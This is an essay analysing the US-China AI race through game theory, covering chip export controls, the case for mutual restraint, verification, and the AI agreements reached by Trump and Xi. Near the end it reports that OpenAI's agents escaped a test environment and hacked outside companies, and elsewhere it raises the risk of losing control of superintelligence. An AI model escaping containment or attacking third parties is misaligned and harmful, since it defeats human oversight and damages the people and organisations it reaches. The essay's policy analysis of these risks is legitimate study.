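This is not yet a deterrence standoff. Neither government has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, although Stokes's proposals show that some Americans are thinking about it. Rendall and colleagues expect governments' skepticism about superintelligence to lower the risk of a preventive war, but also to make governments underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. They think this could change if one side saw that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly. The United States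 risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

### What export controls do in each game

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in other countries' data centers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap in its chip controls with a new rule. According to BIS (2026), the rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping the chips.

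Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, and to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, though the requirement for those five countries has an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

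If the race is zero-sum, any control that works is a gain for the United States. In the example with no danger, cutting China's chance of winning from 20 to 10 percent raises the American payoff from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the Chinese payoff by the same amount. The main question is then whether the control works. Sacks has argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to make its own.

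When both countries share a danger, a larger lead can make an agreement less attractive to the leader. If the American chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the United States prefers a joint race to a joint pause whenever the shared risk is below about 8 percent, up from 6 percent. To stop at a 15 percent risk, it needs slightly more confidence that China will stop too, 75 percent instead of 73.

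In a deterrence standoff, export controls could provoke China, because a country that expects to fall further behind each year has a reason to act while it still can. Taiwan adds to this danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If American rules keep the best of those chips from China, China would lose less than the United States from a war or blockade that stopped production.

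The case for chip controls is strongest if it matters how careful the winner is, because a lead gives the front-runner time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argued for a healthy American lead on these grounds. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the US government would make safety an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern about alignment. They also doubt that the United States could count on securing such a lead without a Chinese attack. The chip rule doesn't require American developers to use any of their lead for safety work.

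Export controls also affect whether anyone could verify compliance with a later agreement. When a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, inspectors can start from those companies' sales records. If the controls push China to build a complete supply chain of its own, those records will cover fewer of China's chips.

### The case for mutual restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the table above, this is true once the risk exceeds 10 percent, in the sense that both countries then prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. But each should pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, matters as much as the first. It argues that governments can constrain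 frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks a pact could provide that confidence without goodwill, through shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce. In the stag hunt, a good inspection system can supply the necessary trust just as well as friendship.

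Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also compare AI competition to a stag hunt, but in their version the reward for cooperating is partly the prevention of mistakes. These include a spiral of escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other, or a reckless use of AI in war. Preventing them is a more modest goal than a joint pause, and two governments could cooperate on it while still competing to build the best models.

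An essay in Lawfare argues that the closer a military technology race is, the more a truce makes sense, so that both powers get transformative AI at about the same time and the balance between them survives. Because the United States is well ahead in computing power, such a truce would require a bigger concession from Washington than from Beijing. The United States would have to give up a lead that many American officials consider their best protection.

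The October 2026 paper by Rendall and colleagues bases its case on three risks of racing: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and the winner might lose control of its AI. The first risk should worry even an official who dismisses the third, because by provoking a race the United States could bring about a Chinese victory that would not otherwise have happened. Improvements in AI are also harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win.

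They review proposals for an international agency, a shared monopoly on advanced research, and restrictions on developing superintelligence. The works they cite on restrictions and moratoriums include *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. But they think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious efforts failed. It would raise the chance that the first country to deploy a superintelligence knew how to align it, and neither country would have to stop.

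Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States pause first and resume only if negotiations fail. How long it could pause depends on the size of its lead. A country six months ahead could pause for a few weeks, but not a year, to see whether its rival would do the same.

### Would an agreement hold?

The first doubt is whether either side could detect cheating. In the stag hunt at a 15 percent risk, the United States had to be 73 percent confident that China would stop too, because stopping alone meant certain defeat. Even imperfect inspections could lower that threshold. If the United States had a 70 percent chance of catching a Chinese violation early enough to resume the race with its old odds, it would need to be only about 45 percent confident.

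They might also stop working over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the computing power needed for a given system halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors could find a 100,000-chip project from its power lines, but a 100-chip project could fit in an ordinary building. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore be temporary, though it would give more time to solve the safety problem.

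The second doubt is about relative power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An example shows when he would be right. Suppose each country values its own safe win at 1, its rival's at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. A race has a 25 percent chance of disaster, and China has a 20 percent chance of winning it. A deal cuts the risk of disaster to 5 percent.

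| | Race | Deal that guarantees the US first place | Deal that slows both and keeps the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the United States | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Value to China | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

China would reject guaranteed second place, even though it makes disaster much less likely, but would accept a deal that kept its chance of winning. Without compensation, it would accept second place only if it valued a safe American win at more than about 0.43. The United States gains 0.32 from guaranteed first place while China loses 0.08, so the United States could compensate China with a share of the benefits, if China could trust it to deliver them later.

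Salib argues that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" China to encourage a deal that binds both countries. In the example, China would accept second place if American pressure could reduce its chance of winning from 20 percent to below about 7 percent. But a threat is useful in bargaining only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. The United States has already imposed many chip controls, so it may have to offer to lift some of them.

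The third doubt is whether China would keep its word. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not hack American companies to steal trade secrets, and by 2018 US officials were accusing it of breaking that promise. In the trade deal of January 2020, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics later calculated that China had bought none of the extra exports, though the pandemic began soon after the signing.

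Beijing has similar reasons to doubt Washington. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and its chip policy has tightened, loosened and tightened again since 2022. These cases are a good argument against relying on promises alone, but a weaker argument against a deal with inspections, particularly if either side could leave as soon as it caught the other cheating.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

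Before Trump and Xi's September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed at the summit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

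The two governments used different terms for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions side by side, and the Chinese one refers only to AI. The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would need a definition that both governments shared.

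On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

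Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs still needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

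These agreements are evidence against a purely zero-sum view, because in a zero-sum contest neither side would want to warn the other of anything. They also address one of the three dangers in the triple-risk paper, a war that begins by mistake. But they don't slow development, so they barely change the payoffs from racing.

The alert channel also depends on each government reporting its own failures. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is unclear whether such a channel would have required Washington to tell Beijing when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked outside companies. A government might prefer to say nothing, because a warning would reveal what its companies'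 models can do and how poorly the companies had contained them. It would have more reason to report an incident that was about to spread across the border anyway.

### What each government can promise

Even a president who wanted to pause would be promising restraint on behalf of companies that compete with one another. Suppose the United States has five leading developers and each would keep to a pause with 90 percent probability. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is only 59 percent. That would still be enough for China, which needed 40 percent in the stag hunt above. But if China had four such developers, the chance that all of them complied would be 66 percent, less than the 73 percent the United States needed.

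A government can improve these odds by enforcing the agreement at home. Washington's current accord with its leading firms is voluntary, so Beijing has little reason to rely on it. Each firm would also know that a domestic rival that broke the pause would draw away its customers and researchers long before anyone in China caught up. This is partly why American developers have asked for rules that bind them all.

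The US government also has to settle disputes among companies about China. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed strengthening them. Officials have also been divided. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Treasury Secretary Bessent then had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether an American concession on chips would last after the official who made it left office.

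Beijing has more power than Washington to direct its companies, but it also wants them to grow quickly and end the country's dependence on foreign technology. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, even though the national plans emphasize practical uses. If the government told these companies to stop pursuing it, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had obeyed, because Chinese employees can't report a violation to the press as Americans can.

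Beijing could enforce a promise more easily than Washington could, but its promise would be harder to check. Inspections would do the most to make China's promise believable. To make its own promise believable, the United States needs a law that lets the government halt a training run, and some of the people such a law would bind are trying to influence who writes it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund in 2025 that raised more than $100 million for candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda". One of the fund's stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.
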